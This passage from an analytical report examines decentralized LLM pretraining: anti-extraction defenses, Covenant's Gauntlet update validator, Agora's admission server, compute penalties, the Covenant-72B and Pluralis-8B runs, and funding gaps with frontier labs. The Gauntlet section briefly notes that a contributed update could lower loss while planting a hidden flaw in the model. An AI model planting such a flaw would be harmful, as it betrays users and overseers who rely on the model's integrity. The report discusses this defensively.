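Splitting a model also affects who can own it. A contributor to Agora sees only one stage, so a network could in principle charge for access to a model that no member can copy. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) addresses the risk that someone could collect the stages one at a time by leaving and rejoining. Its defense periodically multiplies the parameters on one side of a stage boundary by a random matrix and those on the other side by its inverse. The whole model still computes the same thing, but stages copied at different times no longer fit together. In the paper's tests, this added 1.6% to training time, and repairing a mismatched set by further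 training took at least 60% of the tokens needed to train from scratch. The defense protects against outsiders, but Pluralis itself had machines in all seven stages of the Pluralis-8B run and saved checkpoints from them.

### Checking strangers' work

A node in an open network could send junk, or copy someone else's update to collect a reward without doing the training. Covenant's answer is Gauntlet, a system coordinated through the Bittensor blockchain. A validator program tests a sample of the submitted updates in each round by applying each one to the model and measuring the effect on a small batch of data:

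score = loss before the update − loss after the update

To catch copying, Gauntlet assigns each node its own data. An honest node's update should reduce the loss most on that data, so a node gets a negative score if its update reduces the loss more on random data. The validator also checks every node for basic faults, such as being out of sync with the shared model. Because a single test on a small batch is noisy, the validator keeps a running ranking of the nodes, much as online games rank players. It then picks the updates to include and scales them by their typical size, so that no single node can dominate the average.

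On average, nodes submitted 24.4 updates in each round and Gauntlet used 16.9 of them, so about three in ten contributed nothing to the model. Some of the surplus was deliberate, since it provided instant replacements for nodes that dropped out. The 94.5% utilization figure does not account for the unused updates. A good loss score also doesn't prove that a node's operator is honest, since an update could lower the average loss and still plant a hidden flaw in the model.

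Agora relies more on screening machines before they join. An admission server checks a machine's memory, connection and identity, and verifies that it runs unmodified software. It then issues a signed, short-lived pass that other machines can check for themselves. The server can remove a bad participant by refusing to renew its pass. It is therefore a central authority over who takes part, even though it isn't involved in the training itself.

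### Machines that come and go

Home users switch their computers off, and rented machines disappear without notice. In ordinary data-parallel training, one missing machine stops all the others. During the Pluralis-8B run, machines joined 669 times and left 607 times. The coordinating programs sent work only to responding machines, and sent more to the faster ones. Averaging rounds went ahead with whatever parameters had arrived. In tests on a 1-billion-parameter model, training suffered only when participation in the averaging fell below about 85%.

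Machines that join partway through training pose a subtler problem, because the parameters they download are out of date by the time the download finishes. In Agora, a new machine spends 400 steps receiving averages without contributing to them, then 100 steps training on real data before its results count. At about 50 seconds per step, this takes roughly seven hours.

Pluralis still supplied the most reliable parts of the network. It ran the first and last stages entirely on its own cloud machines, which made up 30% of the pooled computing power, and kept four more in each middle stage. Only Pluralis machines calculated the averages. The run shows that a network with a stable core of machines can handle other contributors joining and leaving, but it doesn't show that a network can work without that core.

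Google DeepMind has studied the same problem for its own data centers, which have so many chips that failures are routine. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that splits a cluster into eight groups, which train independently and exchange fragments through a central program that never waits for all eight. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips, each failing about once a year, a chip failed about every 26 seconds. The system did useful work 88% of the time, compared with 58% for a standard method that drops failed chips and carries on.

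The same experiments show that never waiting for slower chips hurts performance. On a mix of faster and slower chips, a model trained by merging updates as soon as one group was ready scored 25.7 on a set of image tests, while one trained by waiting for all eight groups scored 37.6. Adding a short grace period for slower groups brought the score back up to 37.0 without leaving any chips idle.

### How much computation is wasted

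Decentralized training is less efficient because the model learns less from each operation and the chips spend time idle. Epoch AI estimates that going from one node to eight with DiLoCo hurts the model as much as cutting the training computation by a factor of 1.5. It bases this on experiments by Charles and colleagues, who trained models of up to 2.4 billion parameters using one, two, four and eight copies of the model and tuned the settings for each.

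In their results, the penalty shrinks as the model grows. With eight copies, the loss was 3.9% higher than with ordinary training at 35 million parameters, 2.0% higher at 335 million and 1.1% higher at 2.4 billion. Their formula for ordinary training has loss proportional to the number of parameters to the power −0.0953. If tokens grow in proportion to parameters, these gaps mean that training with eight copies needs about 2.2, 1.5 and 1.25 times as much computation to reach the same loss.

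The penalty may not keep shrinking as models grow. Charles and colleagues also trained larger models with up to four copies, using predicted settings instead of tuned ones. With four copies, the loss was 0.26% higher than with ordinary training at 2.4 billion parameters, 0.27% higher at 4 billion and 0.29% higher at 10 billion. That is a penalty of only about 6% in computation, but it had stopped falling.

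For 10,000 nodes, Epoch AI suggests a penalty of about 6-fold. That figure follows if every eightfold increase in nodes multiplies the penalty by 1.5, since 10,000 is 8 to the power 4.43 and 1.5 to the same power is 6. The formula that Charles and colleagues fitted to all their runs together gives a penalty closer to 9-fold. Both figures are long extrapolations, since the experiments by Charles and colleagues stopped at eight copies, Google DeepMind's at 16 and Covenant's run at 20.

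A 6-fold penalty would lower a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index by about 7 points and, at the growth rates Epoch AI assumed, delay catching up with the labs by about 1.3 years. But the penalty depends on how many full copies of the model are training, not on the number of machines. Ten thousand machines arranged as 100 copies, each spread over 100 machines, would face a penalty closer to 2.5-fold if the same rule held. Nobody has tried anything close to that size.

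Google DeepMind's 2026 results suggest that the penalty is small at eight copies. A 5-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens averaged 69.8 on text tests and 58.8 on image tests, against 70.1 and 58.7 for ordinary training. Models with 2 and 9 billion parameters also matched their ordinarily trained counterparts. But benchmark scores are a less sensitive measure than loss and could easily hide a difference of 1%. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a larger test second-hand, in which a 12-billion-parameter model trained across four US regions matched training in a single data center. The links between regions ran at 2 to 5 gigabits per second, at least 33 times the speed of a home upload.

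Agora's main loss is idle time. Per unit of computing power, Agora processed 63% as many tokens as a standard data-center setup training a similar model on H100 chips, so a network would need about 1.6 times as much hardware to keep pace. Long's 2024 essay cited a roughly twofold slowdown for an earlier pipeline system with a 1.3-billion-parameter model, so efficiency has improved even as the models have grown.

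Pluralis also trained a comparison model on a dedicated cluster for 27,000 steps, a little under half the length of the Pluralis-8B run. Over those steps, Pluralis-8B's loss was slightly higher. The comparison model used the same 51-dimensional restriction and partial averaging, so the comparison measures the harm done by unreliable machines but not by these compression methods. The gap between Pluralis-8B and a model trained without these methods could be larger.

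### Whether bandwidth is still the limit

Bandwidth is not the bottleneck for runs of the size attempted so far. In the Pluralis-8B run, a faster connection did not increase throughput once a machine met the minimum of 200 megabits per second. Throughput depended on delay and the type of graphics card. At the contributors' median download speed of 703 megabits per second, the compressed activations take about 10 milliseconds to arrive, but machines in the middle stages typically waited about 140 milliseconds for their next piece of work.

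Epoch AI expects that much larger runs are possible. It estimates that shorter numbers and sparser updates would have let INTELLECT-1's network handle about 64 times as much training computation, and that exchanging fragments during training would multiply that by another 4. Together, these methods would raise the run from 6 × 10²² to about 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just past the European threshold. Nobody has tested them all together at that scale.

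Luo, Cai and colleagues (2026) are more cautious in *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge*. They argue that mixed hardware, unstable connections and institutional firewalls "remain unsolved at the scale that democratized training requires." Their own trials, across several universities, involved models of about a billion parameters or fewer. They note that many campus networks block incoming connections, and that combining updates from chips that use different number formats can introduce errors that nobody notices.

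Bandwidth still limits who can take part. Agora's simulations showed more failed exchanges at 50 and 100 megabits per second than at 200, and Covenant's method needs both data center chips and a fast connection. A typical home computer can't join either run. A network that requires expensive GPUs and fast connections can draw on only a small fraction of the world's computers.

A network with both a 1.5-fold learning penalty and Agora's idle time would need about 2.4 times as much hardware as a data center to train an equally good model. Eliminating every loss from slow connections would still leave nearly all of the roughly 1,000-fold gap in training computation, so the size of decentralized runs now depends mainly on how many suitable machines a network can attract and keep.

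## What decentralized training runs have produced

The main pretraining runs by decentralized networks are INTELLECT-1 in 2024, Consilience in 2025, and Covenant-72B and Pluralis-8B in 2026. Their size and test scores show how far the networks are behind the frontier and whether the runs have kept growing as fast as Epoch AI estimated.

### Four runs

Prime Intellect first reproduced Google DeepMind's DiLoCo experiments with a 1-billion-parameter model, then used the method to train INTELLECT-1, which has 10 billion parameters. At its peak, the network had about 14 nodes with a total of 112 Nvidia H100 data center chips. Training on a trillion tokens took about six weeks and finished in November 2024. Prime Intellect invited anyone to offer computing power through its platform, but Lidin and colleagues class the run as whitelisted, meaning the organizers approved the contributors.

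The start-up Nous Research runs a network called Psyche and coordinates it through the Solana blockchain. The company's *Announcing Nous Psyche on Solana* describes a 2024 test with a 15-billion-parameter model. Nous Research then trained Consilience, a 40-billion-parameter model, on 1.2 trillion tokens with approved contributors. Its *The Next Phase of Psyche* called this the largest distributed pretraining run up to that time. The resulting model was weak. Lidin and colleagues found that a checkpoint from the run scored 24.2% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, where random guessing gives 25%. INTELLECT-1 scored 32.7% with about a fifth of the training computation.

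Anyone with the required eight B200 chips could join the training run for Covenant-72B, which was released in March 2026. At least 70 nodes took part over the whole run, but no more than 20 contributed to any one update. The published settings imply about 80 days of continuous training. Each node processed 11.8 million tokens per 21-minute round, and an average of 16.9 nodes contributed, so 1.1 trillion tokens took about 5,500 rounds. The team had planned for more nodes than took part, and it had to lengthen the training schedule partway through.

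The 40-day Pluralis-8B run finished in May 2026, and Avraham and colleagues published the results in July. The run used 330 contributed nodes, mostly consumer graphics cards, which made it closer to the popular picture of decentralized AI than Covenant's run, but it was also much smaller. The average Covenant node did roughly a hundred times as much computation as the average contributed node in the Pluralis run.

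The table compares each run's computation, estimated as 6 × parameters × tokens, with that of Grok 4, which Epoch AI still listed in mid-2026 as the largest known training run.

| Run | Date | Parameters | Tokens | Who could join | Training FLOP | Grok 4 used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | November 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | Approved contributors | 6 × 10²² | 8,300 times as much |
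| Consilience | 2025 | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | Approved contributors | 2.9 × 10²³ | 1,700 times as much |
| Covenant-72B | March 2026 | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | Anyone | 4.8 × 10²³ | 1,050 times as much |
| Pluralis-8B | May 2026 | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | Anyone | 2.6 × 10²² | 19,000 times as much |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | Not public | Not public | xAI only | about 5 × 10²⁶ | – |

A model can advance the frontier with less computation than Grok 4 used. According to Sam McCandlish, some Claude models that did so in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, or at most about 210 times as much as Covenant-72B. Anthropic evidently got more out of each operation than xAI had a year earlier. A decentralized network that matched the computation behind those Claude models would still need equally good methods and data to match their abilities.

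### Covenant-72B against older models

Lidin and colleagues compared Covenant-72B with LLaMA-2-70B from Meta and K2 from the open research project LLM360. Both models are similar in size to Covenant-72B and were trained in data centers. ARC-Challenge consists of school science questions. In HellaSwag, a model picks the most plausible continuation of a short passage, and in WinoGrande, it picks which of two nouns completes a sentence. The scores are percentages of correct answers.

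| | INTELLECT-1 | Covenant-72B | LLM360 K2 | LLaMA-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training FLOP | 0.6 × 10²³ | 4.8 × 10²³ | 5.5 × 10²³ | 8.4 × 10²³ |
| MMLU | 32.7 | 67.1 | 65.5 | 65.6 |
| ARC-Challenge | 44.8 | 56.8 | 53.8 | 57.4 |
| HellaSwag | 70.3 | 80.6 | 82.9 | 84.3 |
| WinoGrande | 63.3 | 75.9 | 76.4 | 80.4 |

Covenant-72B roughly matched LLaMA-2-70B with 57% of the computation, which is an achievement for a network that strangers could join. The result shows that training a model of this size over the internet does not have to waste most of the computation.

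The comparison cannot show how much work was wasted, however, because Covenant-72B had better data. Its main source of web text, DCLM, appeared in 2024, a year after LLaMA-2. Covenant-72B also finished training on 14 billion tokens of higher-quality text, about a quarter of them instructions with answers, which improved its scores on harder tests. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that they did not control for such differences. A controlled test would require training the same model on the same data in a data center.

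LLaMA-2-70B is a sensible baseline for judging Covenant-72B's efficiency because the two models are about the same size. But Meta released LLaMA-2-70B in July 2023, so it was already 32 months old when Covenant-72B matched it, which makes the comparison a poor measure of distance from the frontier.

The tests are also old and easy by the standards of 2026, with short multiple-choice questions. Covenant AI's fine-tuned chat version had mixed results on some harder tests. It scored 26.3% on competition mathematics, ahead of the chat versions of K2 (19.1%) and LLaMA-2 (10.7%). It scored 55.0% on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, behind K2 (69.8%) and LLaMA-2 (63.2%). On MuSR, which tests reasoning over long stories such as murder mysteries, it scored slightly below even the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2.

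None of these tests involves agent work, such as fixing a bug in a large program over many steps. Covenant-72B is poorly suited to such work. The team trained it on passages of 2,048 tokens and extended this only to 8,192, or about 6,000 English words, during fine-tuning. The files, instructions and results of earlier actions that an agent has to keep track of can easily exceed that length. The team also left examples of step-by-step reasoning out of the fine-tuning data.

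### The lag in years

The lag behind the frontier is longer than 32 months, because OpenAI had released GPT-4, a stronger model, four months before LLaMA-2-70B came out in 2023. GPT-4 solved 92% of a standard set of grade-school math problems, while Covenant-72B's chat version solved 64%. The frontier had therefore passed Covenant-72B's general level at least three years before March 2026.

DeepMind reported in March 2022 that its older Chinchilla model scored 67.5% on MMLU when shown five example questions first. Covenant-72B's chat version scored 67.4% under the same condition, which suggests a lag of about four years. A reasonable estimate of the lag at release is three to four years.

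The estimate could be wrong in either direction. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark judged in his newsletter *ImportAI 449* (2026) that people would have been pleased with the model in 2023 or 2024, which suggests a lag of only two or three years. The mathematics score also points to a shorter lag, while the two weak reasoning scores point to a longer one. MMLU mostly tests knowledge, which newer training data can improve without making a model much better at anything else.

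Measured by computation alone, decentralized training is about five years behind the frontier. If frontier runs grow 5-fold a year, the largest run in early 2021, 4.3 years before Grok 4's release, was 1,050 times smaller than Grok 4. With Epoch AI's range of 4-fold to 6-fold annual growth, the lag is between four and a half and nearly six years. Covenant-72B performed better than its training computation would suggest because it could use data and methods that were not available in 2021.

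### Whether runs still grow 20-fold a year

Epoch AI's estimate of 20-fold yearly growth is based on a 600,000-fold increase in training compute since 2020. Dividing the compute of the largest 2025 run by 600,000 puts the starting point at about 10¹⁸ FLOP, which a single A100, an Nvidia data center chip from 2020, can do in about three hours. Fast growth is easy from such a small base because one well-funded project can multiply the record many times over.

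Growth has since been much slower. Covenant-72B used 7.9 times as much computation as INTELLECT-1 and came out about 15 months later. That is roughly 5-fold growth a year, the same as the frontier's. If computation had grown 20-fold a year, the largest run of March 2026 would have used about six times as much as Covenant-72B.

The two networks also had few machines. INTELLECT-1 peaked at about 14 nodes and Covenant-72B at 20, mostly with eight chips each, so most of the increase in training compute came from faster chips and a longer run. To grow much further, networks will have to attract many more participants or much richer ones.

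Epoch AI may also have overestimated the speed of the network that trained Covenant-72B. It estimated an effective speed of 9 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, about 300 times slower than a frontier data center. The settings that Lidin and colleagues published imply an average of about 7 × 10¹⁶, which would make the network more than 4,000 times slower.

From Covenant-72B, 20-fold growth predicts a run of about 4.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP by December 2026:

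4.8 × 10²³ × 20^0.75 ≈ 4.5 × 10²⁴

No network has announced a finished run even a quarter that size. A secret one is unlikely, since these projects depend on publicity to attract contributors and investors.

Several projects have announced models with more parameters than Covenant-72B, but a large model trained briefly takes little computation. The start-up Macrocosmos split a 100-billion-parameter model across single A100 chips. The company's Cruz, in *Orion-100B*, reports about 65% of the speed of an equivalent data center setup, and calls it an "early pretraining run". TAO Daily's *Macrocosmos’ Orion-100B Raises the Ceiling for Decentralized AI Training* calls it the largest decentralized run ever announced. It used only 48 chips, however, in five US data centers. An A100 can do at most 312 trillion operations per second, and the run used about 30% of that capacity:

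48 × 312 × 10¹² × 0.3 ≈ 4.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second

At that speed, Orion would need more than three years to match Covenant-72B's computation and over 30 to reach the trend line.

Other large models also demonstrate a method. 0G's *DiLoCoX* describes training a 107-billion-parameter model in 2025 over ordinary 1-gigabit connections. CryptoDiffer's *0G Labs Begins Public Retrain of 107B Parameter AI Model* (2026) reported in March that the company had started retraining it in public. Victor's *Bittensor This Week* reports that in May the developer Jon Durbin showed a 176-billion-parameter model being trained across four nodes. These projects are evidence that the software can handle large models, but not that anyone has gathered enough chips to train one fully.

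Enough chips may exist for a decentralized run of 4.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Gensyn, a marketplace for AI computing, opened its main network in April 2026 and reported capacity equal to more than 5,000 H100s, according to BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026). BlockEden.xyz sells services to blockchain developers, so the figure needs some caution. If the figure is right, the chips could finish the run in about five weeks if they all worked on one model at 30% of their capacity. But chip owners in a marketplace rent to many separate jobs, and somebody would have to pay for all the chips at once to use them for a single run.

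### What became of the networks

In April 2026, Covenant AI left Bittensor, the network on which it had trained Covenant-72B, without building a successor there. Bittensor is a blockchain that pays contributors in its own token and is divided into "subnets" for different tasks. Covenant AI had run three subnets, for pretraining (Templar), renting out computing power, and reinforcement learning, according to its *Checkpoint-One*. The company's founder, Sam Dare, accused Bittensor co-founder Jacob Steeves of controlling the network and cutting off the subnets' token payments, according to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026). Steeves did not answer the accusations directly. Dare said Covenant AI would continue its work on decentralized training elsewhere.

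Steeves rebuilt the pretraining subnet within days under the name Teutonic, according to TAO Daily. BlockEden.xyz reported a public commitment to train a trillion-parameter model there by late May. Teutonic-I, the model the subnet finished in August, has 8.6 billion parameters.

In Teutonic, participants compete to improve a model instead of pooling their computers as in the earlier runs. Each downloads the current best version, trains it separately by any method, and submits the result. If the submission predicts a fresh sample of text better by a set margin, it becomes the new best version. Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B* lists 2,163 such contests in 70 days. Challengers won 203, so more than nine in ten submissions added nothing to the final model.

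Teutonic-I's reported scores are still better than Covenant-72B's, with about an eighth as many parameters. It scored 75.3% on MMLU against 67.1%, and averaged 62.3% against 57.6% over eleven tests. It is hard to know how much the network contributed to this, because the developers have not named the training datasets or said whether they checked them for test questions. Participants were also free to use the outputs of stronger models. *Teutonic 1 Chat Preview* describes the design of a similarly named chat model as part of the lineage of Qwen3.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

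Teutonic's next model has about 110 billion parameters but uses only 7.3 billion of them per token. Its parameters were still random numbers when greyAll published the starting version in *Teutonic-II 110B Genesis*. The model would need to train on about 100 trillion tokens to reach 4.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, seven times as many tokens as DeepSeek-V3 was trained on.

Nous Research and Prime Intellect have turned to improving existing models. After Consilience, Nous announced experiments on training data and used its Psyche network to post-train a 36-billion-parameter model from ByteDance. Nous's *Introducing Hermes 4.3* presents the result as a sign that the network could train models for practical use. Prime Intellect moved on to reinforcement learning, first over the internet and then in a data center.

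Pluralis has continued to pretrain models over the internet. Its *What is Agora?* lists a 7.5-billion-parameter run on 36.6 billion tokens in September 2025. Eight months later, Pluralis-8B used about 17 times as much computation, so a single project can still grow very fast from a small start. But the next run, Pluralis-13B in September 2026, processed only 62.4 billion tokens and used about 5 × 10²¹ FLOP. Pluralis describes it as a test of a new design in which machines pass work directly to one another instead of through central programs.

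### Ground lost since 2024

The best decentralized model has fallen further behind the frontier since 2024. When INTELLECT-1 came out in November 2024, no known model had been trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, so the largest known frontier run had used at most about 1,700 times as much compute as INTELLECT-1. Grok 3 was the first model to exceed 10²⁶ FLOP, in February 2025, according to Epoch AI. Covenant-72B is still the largest finished decentralized run, so the ratio is higher now than in November 2024 if any lab has trained a model with 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is less than twice the compute used for Grok 4. If frontier runs have kept growing 5-fold a year since Grok 4, the ratio is now about 10,000.

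The gap in capability has probably widened too. In 2024, INTELLECT-1 was 36 points behind the best public model on the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and if the frontier kept rising by 14 points a year, it reached about 158 by March 2026 and 169 by December. Covenant-72B, released in March, is weaker than GPT-4, which scores about 126. By this estimate, it was at least 32 points behind at its release, which is consistent with no change since 2024, but is at least 43 points behind now. Counting Teutonic-I as decentralized would probably not close the gap, since its MMLU score of 75% is also well below GPT-4's 86%.

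## Money and computing power

The simplest explanation for the widening gap is that frontier labs can spend far more than decentralized networks on computing power, which makes models better. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the up-front cost of a one-gigawatt AI data center at $38 billion, plus $0.9 billion a year to run it. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) concludes that computing power is the biggest factor in which companies can compete at the frontier, and that greater efficiency probably can't make up for having only a tenth as much computing power.

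Each extra dollar spent on training computation improves a model less than the one before. Ho and colleagues estimate that multiplying training computation by ten adds about 9 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so doubling it adds fewer than 3. A lab relying on computing power alone would have to multiply its budget every year to gain points at a steady rate.

### What each side can spend

Anthropic (2026) announced in November that it had received $91.6 billion from its stock-market listing and about $26.0 billion more from a private sale of shares to seven technology companies, before fees. It had already raised $141.1 billion by the end of June, according to *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a commentator's summary of the company's filing. The total is about $259 billion. Revenue from July to September was $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed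 and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). In the same three months, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure, by Epoch AI's count, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

OpenAI's revenue passed an annual rate of $40 billion in August, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI's Revenue Run Rate Tops $40 Billion as IPO Nears* (2026). The company reportedly raised another $11 billion in November at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Deutscher's *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (2026). Epoch AI says OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget.

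Google can pay for AI out of its existing businesses. Its parent, Alphabet, is one of the giant cloud companies known as hyperscalers. In *AI's compute wars* (2026), Axios expected the hyperscalers' combined capital spending on AI to reach nearly $700 billion that year.

Kryś and colleagues' total of about $145 million in venture funding for the most prominent decentralized start-ups is tiny by comparison:

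| Spending or funding | Amount | Multiple of $145 million |
|---|---|---|
| Capital raised by Anthropic | $259 billion | 1,800 |
| Anthropic's computing and infrastructure, July to September 2026 | nearly $10 billion | 69 |
| OpenAI's computing commitment for 2026 | $50 billion | 340 |
| Hyperscalers' AI capital spending in 2026 | nearly $700 billion | 4,800 |

The $145 million is everything the start-ups had raised as of 2025, while the last three rows each cover a single quarter or year. The start-ups' figure also excludes the value of tokens such as Bittensor's. Even if the start-ups and token networks had together raised ten times as much, Anthropic alone would have raised about 180 times their total. At Anthropic's recent rate of spending, $145 million would pay for about 32 hours of computing.

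Epoch AI estimates that spending on computing grows 4-fold a year at Anthropic and 3-fold at OpenAI, so the decentralized networks would have to increase their spending at least 3-fold a year to keep the ratio of the labs' spending to theirs from rising. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. If that continues, the two labs must take a larger share of new chips, pay more for them, or both, which would make chips harder for everyone else to get.

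### Where a lab's computing power goes

AI labs use most of their research computing for work other than training the models they release. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares three companies' research and development spending on computing with the estimated cost of the final training runs for their released models. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on this computing in 2024, with 9.6% going to final runs. The share was 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese companies. The companies spent the rest on experiments of various sizes, generating training data, and models they never released.

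These are shares of spending, not of operations performed. Chips sit idle more often during experiments, either between jobs or after one fails, so final runs probably account for a larger share of operations than of spending. The estimate for MiniMax depends heavily on one video model whose training cost is uncertain. Without that model's family, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%.

Denain and Wu estimate the cost of a final run with this formula:

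cost = FLOP ÷ (peak operations per second × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

These estimates assume Nvidia H800 chips that peak at 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, utilization mostly between 15% and 35% for pretraining, and rents of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip per hour. At 25% utilization and $2 an hour, the 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP used to train Covenant-72B would have cost about $1.1 million in an ordinary data center. The 4.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP run that would have kept decentralized training on its 20-fold trend would cost about $10 million. The start-ups' $145 million would cover that run about 14 times. If they pooled all of it for a single run, they could buy about 6.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly an eighth of what Grok 4 used.

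Networks are so far behind because of the cost of experiments, not the price of one run. A developer who spends everything on one run can't first test which design, data and settings work. If the decentralized start-ups divided their money as OpenAI did in 2024, they could put only about 6.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP into final runs, 1/77 of the computation used to train Grok 4, and would have nothing left for salaries. MiniMax, which is not at the frontier, spent $141 million on research computing in a single year, nearly as much as those start-ups had raised in total.

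A company behind the frontier might need fewer experiments because it can learn from the leaders' results. Denain and Wu therefore expected such companies to use a larger share of their computing power for final training runs. MiniMax fits this pattern but Z.ai does not, and Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to draw a conclusion.

Scattered computers are also well suited to small experiments. A test that fits on one machine needs no fast connection to others, so a network could try thousands of ideas at once. But some methods work well in small models and fail in large ones, or the reverse. Epoch AI notes that testing whether an algorithm keeps working as models grow often takes a lot of computing power. For those tests, a network faces the same obstacles as in a final training run, and it has to overcome them repeatedly.

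The labs' customers help pay for all this. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on training and research in 2025 and $2.7 billion on running models for customers. Parekh calculates that the company's spending on computing and infrastructure fell from $2.51 per dollar of revenue in early 2025 to 48 cents by the second quarter of 2026, as revenue grew much faster than computing costs. Such a lab can pay for much of its next model with the income from the last one. No decentralized network has comparable sales.

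### Hardware that someone else has bought

A decentralized network may need less funding than a lab. Brukhman argues in Fair Observer that it can use devices whose owners have already paid for them. It also avoids the cost of buildings and cooling, which he puts at around half the total cost of owning a data center.

The saving is probably less than half. Epoch AI estimates that servers account for 60% of the total cost of a one-gigawatt site, so a network that had to buy its hardware but got everything else free would save at most 40%. But it would need about 2.4 times as much hardware to train an equally good model, given the losses measured in runs so far, so its total bill would be about 1.44 times the data center's (0.6 × 2.4). Home computers also use electricity and give off heat, even if their owners get no bill for cooling. Using existing hardware can save much more, but only if its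 owners don't expect to earn back what they paid for it.

How much hardware could a network attract in this way? Epoch AI used three comparisons to estimate the limit.

The first is the world's stock of AI chips, most of which are outside the frontier labs. In late 2025 the stock equaled about 15.7 million Nvidia H100s. The largest data centers, such as Anthropic's in New Carlisle, Indiana, each held the equivalent of about 300,000, or less than 2% of the total. Epoch AI more recently estimated the stock at about 20 million and found that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the operational supply at the end of 2025.

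Even a small part of this stock would make a large run. If a network had 1% of the 2025 total for 100 days and used 30% of the chips' capacity, it could perform

157,000 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.3 × 8.64 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP

That is nearly as much as Grok 4 used, and over 800 times as much as Covenant-72B, which used about 160 chips at a time. But chips outside frontier labs aren't necessarily available, because cloud companies own many of them and rent them to paying customers. Epoch AI thinks that a significant fraction could be idle for long periods, though it doesn't estimate how much. It considers gathering the whole stock unrealistic.

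The second comparison is Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, which simulates how proteins move to help drug research. At its peak, volunteers' computers performed 2.43 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. Over 100 days that comes to

2.43 × 10¹⁸ × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP

A run of that size would be about 44 times as large as Covenant-72B's and similar to those behind GPT-4 and Llama 3, but only about 1/24 as large as Grok 4's. The calculation assumes that the network stays at its peak for more than three months and that every operation helps with training. After the 2.4-fold loss, the run would be equivalent to about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP in a data center. Folding@home's tasks were also easier to divide up, because volunteers' machines did not have to keep a shared model in sync.

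Bitcoin is the third comparison, and much the largest. Owners of specialized machines, called miners, compete to guess numbers and earn new coins when they succeed. A mining company put the cost of a quintillion guesses per second at $30 million, including the infrastructure. The network made about 943 quintillion guesses per second:

943 × $30 million ≈ $28 billion

Epoch AI rounds this to $30 billion, about enough for a gigawatt data center that could do a training run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. That was larger than any known run in 2025, but if frontier runs have kept growing 5-fold a year since Grok 4, the largest has already passed it.

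Bitcoin's machines can do little except make these guesses, so none of them could move to AI training. But Bitcoin shows how much equipment strangers will buy when a protocol pays them to run it. An AI network would have to offer similar rewards. For owners to recover $30 billion over four years, the network would have to pay them $7.5 billion a year, before electricity costs. That annual payment is more than 50 times the start-ups' total venture funding.

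If decentralized runs kept growing 5-fold a year, as they did between INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B, they would reach Folding@home's level around mid-2028 and Bitcoin's around mid-2031. This would require enough hardware owners to agree to join, and the frontier would have advanced by then.

### What would draw chips into a network

A chip owner who acts for profit has a simple choice. Joining a training run pays only if

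reward > electricity + rent the chip could earn elsewhere

The rent on data center chips is substantial. Operating an eight-chip Covenant node for the full run of about 80 days took 15,360 chip-hours, which would rent for $23,000 to $46,000 at Denain and Wu's prices. Those prices are for an older, slower chip than the B200s that Covenant required.

A decentralized network that pays full market rent has no cost advantage over a company that rents the same chips, and it uses them less efficiently. Any advantage comes from chips that would otherwise earn less than the market rate: machines idle between rentals, older models, gaming cards in people's homes, or hardware whose owners care about the project.

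Spare chips become harder to find when demand for AI is high. *The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, 2026) summarizes a model in which the world's capacity to generate tokens is growing 3-fold to 4-fold a year, while demand appears to be growing about 10-fold. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic had to rent capacity at short notice. Anthropic told investors that $5.0 billion of short-term capacity in the third quarter cost "significantly more" than similar capacity under multi-year contracts. Even Google, which designs its own AI chips, rents capacity from SpaceX, according to Epoch AI. A network that relies on spare capacity competes in this short-term market, without the discounts of long contracts.

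Home graphics cards are less exposed to this competition. Most have too little memory to run the large models that customers pay for, so their owners give up little by lending them. Pluralis showed that these cards can help with pretraining, but each one contributes very little. The Pluralis-8B run had 330 contributors. At that run's average rate, a run of 4.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP would take about 57,000 contributed nodes working for 40 days, plus a proportional number of Pluralis's own machines.

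Tokens let a network pay people before it has any revenue. Contributors accept an investment instead of wages, because a token is worth only what someone will later pay for it. Bitcoin has shown that tokens can finance an enormous amount of equipment. But contributors also need confidence that the payments will continue. That confidence can break down, as it did when Covenant AI left Bittensor after accusing one of Bittensor's founders of cutting off token payments.

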